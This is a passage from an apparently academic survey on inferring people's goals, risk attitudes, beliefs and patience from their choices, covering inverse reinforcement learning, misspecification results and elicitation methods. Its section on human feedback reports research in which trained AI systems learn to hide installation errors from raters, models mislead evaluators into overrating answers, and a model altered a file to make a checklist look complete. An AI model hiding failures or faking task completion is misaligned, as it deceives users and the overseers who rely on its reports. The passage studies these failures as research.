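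Choices without chance between series of outings would separate the two people, because the rewards add up before U applies. The first person would give up a concert for four films, and the second would give one up for two. Settings without chance reveal nothing about U directly, but they can reveal the rewards, and the machine can then find U from gambles. But this works only if rewards add up. A person who got tired of films would want more than four of them in exchange for a concert, and the machine would overestimate how much they like concerts.

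Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues proposed an early method for learning a person's goals and attitude to risk together in 2017. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended it to people who plan several steps ahead. In both versions, the person judges each plan by the worst odds in a set called a risk envelope, much as in the maxmin rule for ambiguity aversion. The person is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true odds, and considers only the worst outcome if it contains all possible odds.

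If the machine is given the costs, each observed choice rules out some of the possible envelopes. Otherwise, it must also infer how much weight the person puts on each kind of cost, such as being too close to another car or too far behind it. Choices then depend on products of probabilities and weights. For example, if the leading car has a 30% chance of braking, and the driver puts 60% of the weight on being too close and 40% on being too far behind, the product for braking and being too close is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

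| | Too close | Too far behind | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Leader doesn't brake | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Column total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

A machine that learned the four products could recover the probabilities from the row totals and the weights from the column totals. This works only if the weights are the same whether or not the leader brakes, which is another form of the assumption of state-independent utility. If every cost mattered more to the driver when the leader braked, the machine would mistake the extra concern for a higher probability of braking, as with the two homeowners.

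Singh and colleagues tested their method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, that car had a 30% chance each of carrying on, speeding up or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute to train the model and another to test it. Their model predicted the following distance more accurately than a risk-neutral model for all ten drivers, with errors between 3% and 22% lower. The largest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back.

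For this driver, the inferred envelope put the chance of the leader braking between 50% and 85%, when the true chance was 30%. The researchers had told the drivers which maneuvers the leader might make but not how likely each was. Singh and colleagues interpret the envelope as showing that the driver both overweighted the chance of braking and was unsure of it. Caution alone can't explain this, because the envelope of a driver who was only cautious would include the true chance. Taken literally, the envelope means that the driver would value a $100 bet on the leader braking at $50, although the bet pays only $30 on average. A mistaken belief would explain this, and probability weighting might too. The risk-neutral model assumed that drivers knew the true odds, so some of the new model's advantage may come from allowing for wrong beliefs rather than caution.

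Newer methods tend to fix one part of the problem to learn another. A 2024 preprint by Cao, Wu and Xu, which Lazzati and Metelli describe, gives conditions under which behavior identifies a person's utility function and how they discount the future. Its model applies utility to the reward at each step rather than the total, so, like standard discounted utility, it can't separate caution from willingness to shift rewards over time.

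Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards that vary at random even when the person does the same thing in the same situation. Methods that compare only the average total reward can't distinguish a steady reward from a variable one with the same mean. Their method compares the full distribution of totals. It looks for rewards under which the person being imitated is, as nearly as possible, at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given total. If that condition held exactly, anyone who prefers more reward to less would prefer that person's results to the learner's, whatever their attitude to risk. Wu and colleagues report good results on artificial problems, neurobehavioral data and simulated robots.

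However, the method requires researchers to choose the attitude to risk in advance. In the main experiments, the learner usually tries to maximize the average of its worst 5% of results. Someone with that attitude would never prefer the €150 gamble to €50, because the worst 5% of the gamble's results are all zero. If a machine assumed this attitude and then saw a risk-neutral person take the gamble, it would have to change its estimate of what the prizes were worth to them or treat the choice as an error. The method also does not model mistaken beliefs about the odds separately.

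### When the decision rule is also unknown

All these methods assume a form for the person's decision rule and leave only some of its details open. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a machine could learn without assuming a form. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into behavior. The planner can include false beliefs, impatience, caution and every kind of mistake.

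"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function is compatible with any behavior. This is because one possible planner, meaning the process that turns a reward function into behavior, ignores the reward and produces the observed behavior. Even complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation therefore couldn't rule out any reward function.

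Suppose someone makes their choices because they want money and are cautious. The table shows four other explanations that fit those choices equally well.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else |
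| Ignores rewards and does what the person does | 0 for everything |
| Pursues the opposite of its reward, cautiously | Losing money |

Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because each of these planners can reproduce the person's behavior in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli's proof that only one utility function fits the behavior depends on the assumption that the person maximizes the expected utility of total reward.

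Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps that the problem can't be solved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

1. Take the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the behavior. A short extra instruction, to run the planner on the reward, makes it a program for the behavior itself.
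2. Another short instruction turns the behavior into any of the first three explanations in the table, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does.
3. Each of those three explanations is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one that fits, and so at most slightly longer than the true one.

The fourth explanation takes the true one and reverses the signs of the planner and the reward, which also takes very little extra code. A machine therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether someone wants to make money or lose it.

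Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is much more complex than the first three. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a preference for simple explanations would lead a machine away from the true one. Even if they are wrong, the true explanation would only tie with the others. The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation had the shortest code, but they would have to know that explanation first.

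Whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make the person's loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that machines need normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behavior, and that observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about one another's motives and mistakes, so they must already share some such assumptions.

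A machine that rejected the explanations in the table as absurd would still have to choose between the cautious person, the pessimist and the impatient person, whose planners are all reasonable.

### Assuming a few kinds of mistake

One approach is to allow only a few specific departures from rationality. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. They may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open. They may also discount hyperbolically, whether or not they foresee it, and they sometimes make random errors. The model initially treats all values of these properties within set limits as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain a person's route.

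In one case, a person takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café but stops at a donut shop on the way. A standard model would infer either that the person prefers donuts or that they made a mistake. The new model also allows for the possibility that they might not have foreseen the temptation. If so, they must value the café more than the donut shop, because they set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts when they got close.

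In another case, the person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids that donut shop. They may have been avoiding temptation, or they may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The model allows for both explanations, and its estimate of how much the person likes noodles depends on what they believed.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's. When a person in the town chose donuts twice and the café once, the model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café. Without hyperbolic discounting, the model inferred that they preferred donuts. Of the 50 people who saw the same three routes, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. In another experiment, people wrote their own explanations for single routes, and the three most common kinds were also the three the model rated highest.

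This shows that the model's interpretations of behavior are somewhat like people's, but not that either are correct, because the town's residents are fictional and have no true preferences to check against. The 54% is also compatible with an even split. The 59% depends on the model's starting assumptions, and rises if they make large random errors less likely.

The model avoids the absurd explanations because it only allows for people whose choices fall somewhere between random and perfect, which rules out aiming for the worst option. But it doesn't represent attitude to risk separately. A cautious person who avoided the noodle shop because it might be closed would seem to like noodles less than they do, or to be surer than they are that the shop was closed.

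### Learning the mistakes from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid listing the possible mistakes in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person turns rewards into actions, then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards until its actions matched the person's behavior in new tasks.

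This still requires assumptions, the first being that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. Even then, the person could be pursuing the opposite of their reward, so Shah and colleagues tried adding one of two further assumptions. In one version, they told the machine what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the other, they assumed the person is close to rational, so they started the network as a copy of a perfect planner and then adjusted it.

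They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids with seven rewarded squares. Some discounted hyperbolically, and some were shortsighted. Others misjudged the odds that a move would go as planned, so the overconfident took risky routes and the underconfident made long detours. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors. For some of these people, the table shows what share of the maximum reward a machine would earn them by planning with the rewards it inferred. All the methods in the table use the same kind of network.

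| Simulated person | Assume perfect choices | Assume Boltzmann rationality | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, assume nearly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter, with errors | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Sophisticated discounter, with errors | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% |
| Overconfident, with errors | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |
| Underconfident, with errors | 87% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
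| Average of all 12 kinds | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming one. But when the machine was given some of the rewards, the big improvements in these rows were for people with inconsistent time preferences. Learning the planner did no better than assuming Boltzmann rationality for people who misjudged the odds, including the underconfident people, who resemble the pessimist. The scores also don't show whether the network modeled these people's detours as the result of false beliefs or of caution, since a machine can score well just by finding the best square.

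Neural networks also plan imperfectly. When simulated people always chose perfectly, the machine earned 98% of the maximum with an exact model of planning but only about 87% with a learned one. However, with the exact model it earned just 9% when the people made random errors. Shah and colleagues conclude that machines will need both some built-in knowledge of human biases and the flexibility to learn from data.

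They also trained the planner and the rewards together without starting from a perfect planner. For the people who chose perfectly, this version correctly predicted 72% of moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started from a perfect planner. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only about 3% of the maximum.

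## What goes wrong when an AI system mistakes one for another?

Suppose an assistant has seen the cautious person, the pessimist and the impatient person each value the $100 venture at $50. It must choose for each of them between a sure $30 and a fair coin flip for $100, both paid today. The flip is worth 100 × 0.5^(1/0.322), or about $11.60, to the cautious person. It is worth $50 to both the pessimist, who doubts ventures but not coin flips, and the impatient person, who doesn't have to wait for the money.

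The assistant should take the $30 for the cautious person and flip the coin for the other two. If it flips the coin for the cautious person, they lose $18.40, the difference between $30 and $11.60. If it takes the $30 for either of the others, that person loses $20.

Confusing the pessimist with the impatient person does no harm here. It would matter in a choice between $70 today and a sure $100 in a year, because the $100 is worth only $62.50 today to the impatient person and the full $100 to the other two. The table shows the loss from each confusion in both choices, in sure money today.

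| Person | Assistant treats them as | Loss on the coin flip | Loss on the delayed $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Pessimistic | $18.40 | $0 |
| Cautious | Impatient | $18.40 | $30 |
| Pessimistic | Cautious | $20 | $0 |
| Pessimistic | Impatient | $0 | $30 |
| Impatient | Cautious | $20 | $7.50 |
| Impatient | Pessimistic | $0 | $7.50 |

An assistant that only predicts choices about the venture will never notice these mistakes. All three people value the venture at half its prize, whatever the prize is, so an assistant that assumes they are all cautious will predict every such choice correctly. Acting for people doesn't reveal the mistakes either, because an assistant that takes the $30 for the pessimist doesn't find out what the pessimist would have chosen.

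The assistant can even do worse than one that infers nothing. If the three kinds of people are equally common, an assistant that treats everyone as cautious will always take the $30, and people will lose an average of $13.33. An assistant that infers nothing, and so considers all three explanations equally likely, will always flip the coin, and people will lose an average of $6.13.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

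Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same problem in simulations of people who make a series of decisions. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of being in a state s:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + d × V(s′)]

For each action a, the equation adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of each possible next state s′, then averages these sums using the probabilities P. The value of s is the highest of these averages. Chan and colleagues represented each bias as a change to one part of this equation.

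| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Multiply each by exp(ω × the value of that result), then rescale | Optimism if ω is positive, pessimism if it is negative |
| Probabilities | Raise each to a power above 1, then rescale | Illusion of control |
| Reward | Replace it with a logarithmic curve, steeper for losses | Loss aversion |
| Discount factor | Lower it, or ignore everything after a few steps | Myopia |
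| Maximum | Usually pick good actions, but not always | Random error (Boltzmann rationality) |

The pessimistic version tilts probabilities toward bad results in the same way as the worst-case thinker described earlier, but without the penalty.

The researchers generated 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states gave rewards that the observer didn't know. Each reward had four possible levels, so there were 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for up to 30 steps, and the observer used Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each reward function. The score was the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. An observer that began with all 64 equally likely and learned nothing would score log 64, or about 4.16. A higher score would mean that the observer gave the true reward function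 a lower probability after watching the person than before.

When the observer used the Boltzmann model to treat a biased person as merely noisy, its inferences were sometimes worse than the probabilities it started with. In one of the researchers' examples of this, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to enter their plans. The observer mistakes this shortsightedness for a preference and concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger than the near one.

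If the observer knew the bias and its strength, however, biased behavior could be more informative than rational behavior. This was true of every bias at some strength, except the curved reward, the bias closest to utility curvature. Different goals may lead biased people to act differently where rational people would often act alike. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so watching them barely reduced the observer's log loss, from 1.386 with no information to 1.383. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching them cut the loss to 0.690.

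An observer may not need to know a bias exactly. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength gave much better results than treating the person's mistakes as random noise. So did confusing two kinds of myopia, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon. But those two are similar, and mistaking impatience for caution is a bigger error. The tests also used simulated people, because researchers can't check an inference against a real person's true reward function.

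Observers can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, an investor who had never heard of government bonds might seem to enjoy risk. In the worst of the paper's simulations, the robot's beliefs moved strongly toward the opposite of the truth. Other errors were harmless on average, because the effects of assuming too many options and too few cancel out when the person would pick the same option either way.

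### How accurate must the model be?

Behavior alone can't reveal both a person's goals and their decision rule, so a machine has to assume something about the rule, and its assumption will always be at least slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the model of the person leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error as the divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the model's.

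Their first result is that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, they construct a hypothetical person whose behavior matches the model as closely as we like in every situation. The observer still infers this person's reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

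In their illustration, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Their reward depends on a hidden parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes higher numbers more rewarding. If the person picks 0.99, the observer will infer that θ is close to 1. But suppose that when θ is below 0.001, this person's odds of picking a number in a tiny interval around 0.99 are a billion times higher than in the observer's model. The interval is so narrow that this quirk barely affects the person's overall behavior, yet the quirk makes a θ near zero by far the best explanation of this choice. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to be exactly where the data happen to fall.

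Their second result gives conditions under which the error is limited:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average divergence

The average is over the situations the person actually meets. The number k describes how sharply the logarithm of each action's probability curves as the reward parameters change. It must be above zero for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Many natural biases seem to meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where one doesn't. They also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which sets aside ambiguities like the one between the careful driver and the hobbyist.

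For a wrong discount factor, they show that the average divergence is at most

2 × A × R × |d₁ − d₂| / [(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)]

where A is the number of actions, R is the largest possible reward, and d₁ and d₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. There is a similar limit for wrong beliefs about what actions lead to. These limits shrink in proportion to the error, but they can be very loose. With two actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the limit is about 3.6. A model that said someone would take one action 99.98% of the time, when they really took each action half the time, would have about the same divergence.

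The errors were much more predictable in experiments. In one, ten people tried to land a spacecraft in a game, and the observer tried to infer the location of the landing pad from how they flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behavior, then gave the observer a series of models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The inferred location became steadily more accurate as the model became more like the human players.

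This is encouraging, but each new model in the series mixed in more of the right answer. Researchers who don't know the right answer might add impatience to their model when the real problem is a false belief about gravity, so they could not count on the same steady improvement.

Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with any of the standard behavioral models, an AI system must assume exactly the right discount factor and transition probabilities to guarantee that the reward it infers has the same best plans as the true one. Some other errors are harmless. For example, a system using the Boltzmann model can assume the wrong amount of randomness and still rank every plan correctly.

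A small error in the assumed discount factor can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the two functions rank all plans identically and 0.5 means that they have almost nothing in common. They found that the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities.

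The van example shows where such large errors come from. The careful driver has a discount factor of 0.9, and their log odds of having the van serviced are 0.8. A machine that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.89 will accept any gain g from a sound van and any cost c of a service for which

0.89 × g − c = 0.8

If the machine then plans for the driver with the correct discount factor, the log odds become 0.9 × g − c, which is 0.8 + 0.01 × g. For any gain between 0 and 4, the machine would have the van serviced in 69% or 70% of years, which is almost exactly right. It would favor skipping the service only if it inferred a gain below −80, which would describe someone who hates having a sound van but enjoys servicing it enough to do it anyway.

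A small error in the transition probabilities has a similar effect. Suppose a machine assumes that a person thinks a venture has an 80% chance of success. A bonus of 20 for success and a penalty of 80 for failure would then cancel out on average, so under that assumption the person's choices can't reveal whether the two are part of their reward. But if the person thinks the chance is 79%, the bonus and penalty are worth −1 on average. Multiplying both by a thousand would make that average −1,000.

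The theorems cover every possible reward function, including ones as strange as these. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding some reward functions might restore the guarantee, as long as the true reward isn't one of them. They also criticize how Hong and colleagues measure error, because a reward function with very small values and its exact opposite are close together by that measure, even though they rank all plans in opposite orders.

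How much a small error matters therefore depends on how much the machine already knows about what people might want. But the errors in the venture example are large. An assistant that assumes everyone knows the odds is wrong about the pessimist's belief by 30 percentage points, and no reasonable limit on rewards would stop it from mistaking the pessimism for ordinary caution.

### Predictions that survive a wrong explanation

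An AI system can be wrong about a person's rewards and still make some correct predictions. The careful driver and the hobbyist, for example, respond identically to a subsidy for servicing. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which predictions stay correct even when the inferred rewards are wrong.

In their main example, a firm decides in each period whether to operate in a market. It pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each period after that, and it receives 10 for its equipment when it leaves. An economist who sees the firm's choices and its operating profits can't identify all three amounts, so economists usually assume that either the fixed cost or the value of the equipment is zero. Either assumption can fit the firm's behavior perfectly. The table shows the firm's predicted chance of entering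 when demand is weak under each assumption, for two subsidies that would really have the same effect.

| | Cost of entry | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.9 | Subsidy of 10% of the entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 9 | 73% | 80% | 80% |
| Assume the equipment is worth nothing | −0.5 | 73% | 80% | 73% |
| Assume there is no fixed cost | 113.5 | 73% | 80% | 99.8% |

The subsidy of 0.9 has the same predicted effect in all three rows because it adds a known amount to the reward for entering. The effect of the percentage subsidy depends on the entry cost, which the economist has estimated wrongly. In the second row, the estimated cost is negative, so the "subsidy" acts as a small tax and the predicted chance of entry falls slightly. The third row also overstates the firm's benefit about 16-fold.

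Predictions about what people will do if they lose an option are also safe, but predictions about what they will do if their actions have different consequences are not safe in general. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same contrast in data on American farmland. Two versions of a model predicted the same change in land use after a lasting change in crop returns, but one predicted that higher fertilizer costs would raise planting and the other predicted that they would lower it.

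An assistant also needs to estimate how much better off its choices will make someone. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this requires stronger conditions than predicting what the person will do. An assistant that correctly predicts how someone would respond to a change may therefore be unable to estimate how much the change would help them.

These results cover only ambiguity about rewards, because the researchers treat beliefs and the discount factor as known. If those are also uncertain, fewer predictions are safe. In the venture example, an assistant that doesn't know which of the three people it serves can safely predict how that person will respond to a larger prize, but not to a shorter delay or to learning the true odds.

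### When raters misjudge what a system did

Developers train many AI systems, including most chatbots, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model learns to predict which output they will prefer, usually by assuming they follow the Boltzmann rule. The developers then train the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

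Ratings combine risk attitudes, beliefs and patience, as other choices do. If the cautious person, the pessimist and the impatient person compared advice to take the $50 with advice to invest in the venture, each would rate the two equally, and a reward model would learn the same thing from all three. Raters can also be wrong about what the system has done. In a 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it had succeeded when the hand was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behavior.

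Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe how such a belief enters the learned reward. Let G(s) be the true value to the rater of a series of events s, and let o(s) be the part of it that the rater sees. The rater then gives each series of events s′ that might have happened a probability B(s′ | o(s)). If the rater always sees the same thing when the same events occur, standard training credits the events with the value

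G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

The sum is over everything the rater thinks might have happened, so the system learns the value of what the rater believes it did and treats this as the value of what it really did.

In one of the researchers' examples, an AI system installs software for a user and can suppress error messages. Suppose half of attempts succeed, and a rater who sees no message thinks there is a 20% chance the system hid a failure and an 80% chance it didn't try. The values below are illustrative.

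| What happened | True value | What the rater sees | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful installation | 10 | Success message | 10 |
| Failure, error shown | −5 | Error message | −5 |
| Failure, error hidden | −8 | Nothing | −1.6 |
| No attempt | 0 | Nothing | −1.6 |

Trying openly has an average value of 2.5. Trying with errors suppressed has an average learned value of 4.2 but a true value of 1, so the system learns to hide its errors. If the rater thought silence meant a hidden failure more than 62.5% of the time, hiding errors would no longer have the higher learned value.

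But a rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the system can print a long log that the user would rather not see. If the rater assumes that silence means the system skipped the task, the system learns to print the log every time.

Lang and colleagues call the first problem "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification." They prove that if training leads the system to choose an inferior plan over the best one, the inferior plan must involve at least one of these problems. In simulations of the two examples, systems switched behaviors almost exactly where the theory predicted.

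Developers could avoid some of these errors by including the rater's beliefs in the reward model. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best action, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three. One of the three was luck, because the ratings in that case also fitted other reward functions. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the rater whether or not the system was suppressing errors. Developers can therefore infer only an average value for the two kinds of success, even if they know exactly what the rater believes. When only one set of values fits the ratings, a small error in the model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

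Specifying a rater's probability for every possible series of events would be impractical, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs in terms of fewer features that the rater cares about, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If developers know the rater thought it had, they can attribute the good rating to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If a rater believes every finished program is also free of errors, developers can infer only the combined value of the two features from the ratings. Lang and Forré propose using AI models to represent what raters believe, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

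Some failures caused by raters' beliefs have already happened with real people. Besides the robot hand, Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study in which language models misled people with limited time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs. In another 2024 study, a model deceived an evaluator by altering a file to make a checklist look complete, but that evaluator was simulated.

Most of the evidence that machines will confuse caution, pessimism and impatience, and harm people as a result, comes from proofs, calculations and simulations. None of the studies in this section had a machine infer a real person's attitude to risk and then choose for them. Such a test is difficult because researchers would need to know what the person really wanted. Hong and colleagues could check their inferences about human players only because the researchers had chosen the landing pad's location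 themselves.

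## What should an observer vary or ask to separate them?

An observer who can choose the questions needs only three to tell the cautious person, the pessimist and the impatient person apart.

| Question | Cautious | Pessimistic | Impatient | What the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sum today is as good as a sure $100 in a year? | $100 | $100 | $62.50 | The person trusts the payer |
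| What sum today is as good as a fair coin flip for $100, paid today? | $11.60 | $50 | $50 | The person accepts the 50% chance and gives it its full weight |
| What red share of a wheel makes a $100 bet on red as good as a $100 bet on the venture? | 80% | 50% | 80% | $100 is worth the same whether or not the venture succeeds, and the person doesn't mind unknown odds |

The questions also work when risk attitude, time preference and beliefs all affect a person's choices. Suppose someone answers $90.60 for the sure payment, $31.50 for the coin flip and 70% for the wheel. Then a = log 0.5 / log 0.315 = 0.6, d = 0.906^0.6, or about 0.94, and p = 0.7. The observer calculates a first because correcting the sure payment for curvature requires it. This correction works only if the same curve applies to gambles and delays.

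The three estimates imply a value for the venture, so the observer can then check them against the original choice. Suppose a patient person values every dollar equally and knows the odds, but weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's formula. This person values the coin flip at $42, so the observer infers that a is 0.8 and predicts a value of $76 for the venture. The person actually values it at $61, which shows that one of the assumptions is wrong, though not which one.

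The check can't distinguish the pessimist from the ambiguity-averse person described earlier, who would give the same three answers and pay the same $50 for the venture. The observer should therefore also offer a bet on failure.

### Paying people to state a belief

The wheel question measures a matching probability, which takes a series of choices to find. A scoring rule is quicker. The observer asks for a probability and pays more the closer it turns out to be to what happened. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person who reports a probability r that the venture will succeed might receive

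$100 × [1 − (1 − r)²] if it succeeds, and $100 × (1 − r²) if it fails.

If someone believes the chance is p and cares only about the average payment, raising r slightly brings a gain proportional to p × (1 − r) and a loss proportional to (1 − p) × r. These are equal only when r equals p, so reporting p gives the highest average payment.

Risk aversion distorts the report because a cautious person wants the two payments closer together and can move r toward 50% to do this. The cautious person in our example believes the chance is 80% but would report 72%. An observer who took this at face value would think the person was slightly pessimistic.

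The observer can avoid this distortion by paying in lottery chances. The same formulas then set the person's chance of winning a fixed $100 rather than nothing. Anyone who prefers $100 to nothing wants the highest overall chance of winning, so the cautious person would report 80%. But this works only if people combine the chances correctly. As Aguirregabiria and Xie (2016) note in *Identification of Biased Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data*, a reanalysis of one set of experimental games found that payment in chances did not make players risk-neutral.

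An observer can also ask people about their beliefs in a survey. Manski's *Measuring Expectations* describes how economists since the early 1990s have asked people for the probability of important events in their own lives. He argues that researchers should use such answers to test or replace their assumptions about what people expect. Because no payment depends on the answer, utility curvature can't distort it, but people also have no financial incentive to answer carefully. Someone who says the venture has a 50% chance may be pessimistic or may have no idea what the chance is. Aguirregabiria and Xie also cite experiments in which people's stated beliefs differed from the beliefs their actions implied, and in which asking about beliefs before a game changed how people played it.

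### Detecting a misreported belief

Even the best payment scheme can fail when the person has a stake in the event. Democrats and Republicans often give very different chances of their candidates winning an election. They may really disagree, or they may exaggerate. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, shows how one more choice can reveal an exaggeration. With payment in lottery chances,

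reported odds = true odds × (value of the prize if the event happens / value of the prize if it doesn't)

Suppose a Democrat thinks her candidate has a 50% chance of winning, but she would value the prize 1.5 times as much after a win as after a loss. She will report 60%. The same formula applies to matching probabilities.

Tsakas adds an action that everyone agrees would help the candidate, such as a donation to the campaign. The observer offers the Democrat a choice between two coin tosses.

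| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Joint toss | She wins the prize and the campaign gets the donation | Neither |
| Split toss | She wins the prize | The campaign gets the donation |

The donation is equally likely in both tosses, so her choice between them can't affect the election. But in the joint toss, she gets the prize when her candidate's chances are better. She will therefore prefer the joint toss if the prize is worth more to her after a win, which is also when her report is too high. If she prefers the split toss, her report is too low, and if she is indifferent, it is accurate.

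The method gives the direction of the error but not its size. Her preference between the two tosses may also be very weak. If the donation raises her candidate's chance from 50% to 51%, the joint toss is worth only 0.4% more to her, so a moment's carelessness could change which toss she picks. Tsakas also warns that the action must not matter to the person directly. If she would enjoy seeing the campaign get the money and wanted to be sure of at least one good result, she might choose the split toss regardless of what she had reported.

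### Changing one payoff at a time

An observer can also learn about beliefs without asking, by changing something that affects only the belief. Aguirregabiria and Xie do this with a game that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran in 2001. Two players, a matcher and a mismatcher, each choose heads or tails. If the choices match, the matcher normally gets 80 cents and the mismatcher gets 40. If they differ, the amounts are reversed. Goeree and Holt changed only what the matcher got when both players chose heads.

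| Matcher's payment if both choose heads | Matchers who chose heads | Mismatchers who chose tails |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 48% | 52% |
| 320 cents | 96% | 84% |
| 44 cents | 8% | 20% |

The mismatchers' own payments never changed, so a change in their beliefs about the matchers must explain why they played differently. Let B be the chance they give to the matcher choosing heads, and L their log odds of choosing tails. Under the Boltzmann rule, L = α + β × B, where α and β depend only on what the payments are worth to them. Comparing the three games, in the order of the table, eliminates both of these unknowns:

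(B₃ − B₁) / (B₂ − B₁) = (L₃ − L₁) / (L₂ − L₁)

The right side is −0.93. If the mismatchers had judged the matchers perfectly, the left side would be (0.08 − 0.48) / (0.96 − 0.48), or −0.83. Aguirregabiria and Xie's formal tests found no significant sign of mistaken beliefs, but with only 25 mismatchers, the tests could have missed fairly large errors.

To recover the beliefs themselves, we need two more restrictions. For example, if we assume that the mismatchers' beliefs were correct in the first two games, they must have given heads a 3% chance in the last one, when the true figure was 8%. Nothing similar works for the matchers. When 96% of them chose heads for 320 cents, they may have valued the money highly or expected their opponents to choose heads too.

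Aguirregabiria and Xie also studied a game where people chose between a safe payment and €15 that they would receive only if enough other players took the same risk. Changing how many others had to join affected beliefs but not payments. People overestimated the chance of success when the requirement was hard to meet and underestimated it when it was easy.

### Choosing the next question

The observer can save time by choosing each question in light of the previous answers. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) develop this idea in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*. Their observer starts with a finite list of candidates. Each candidate combines a cost for every outcome with an attitude to risk and, when decisions continue over time, a discount factor. After each choice, the observer gives every candidate a weight proportional to

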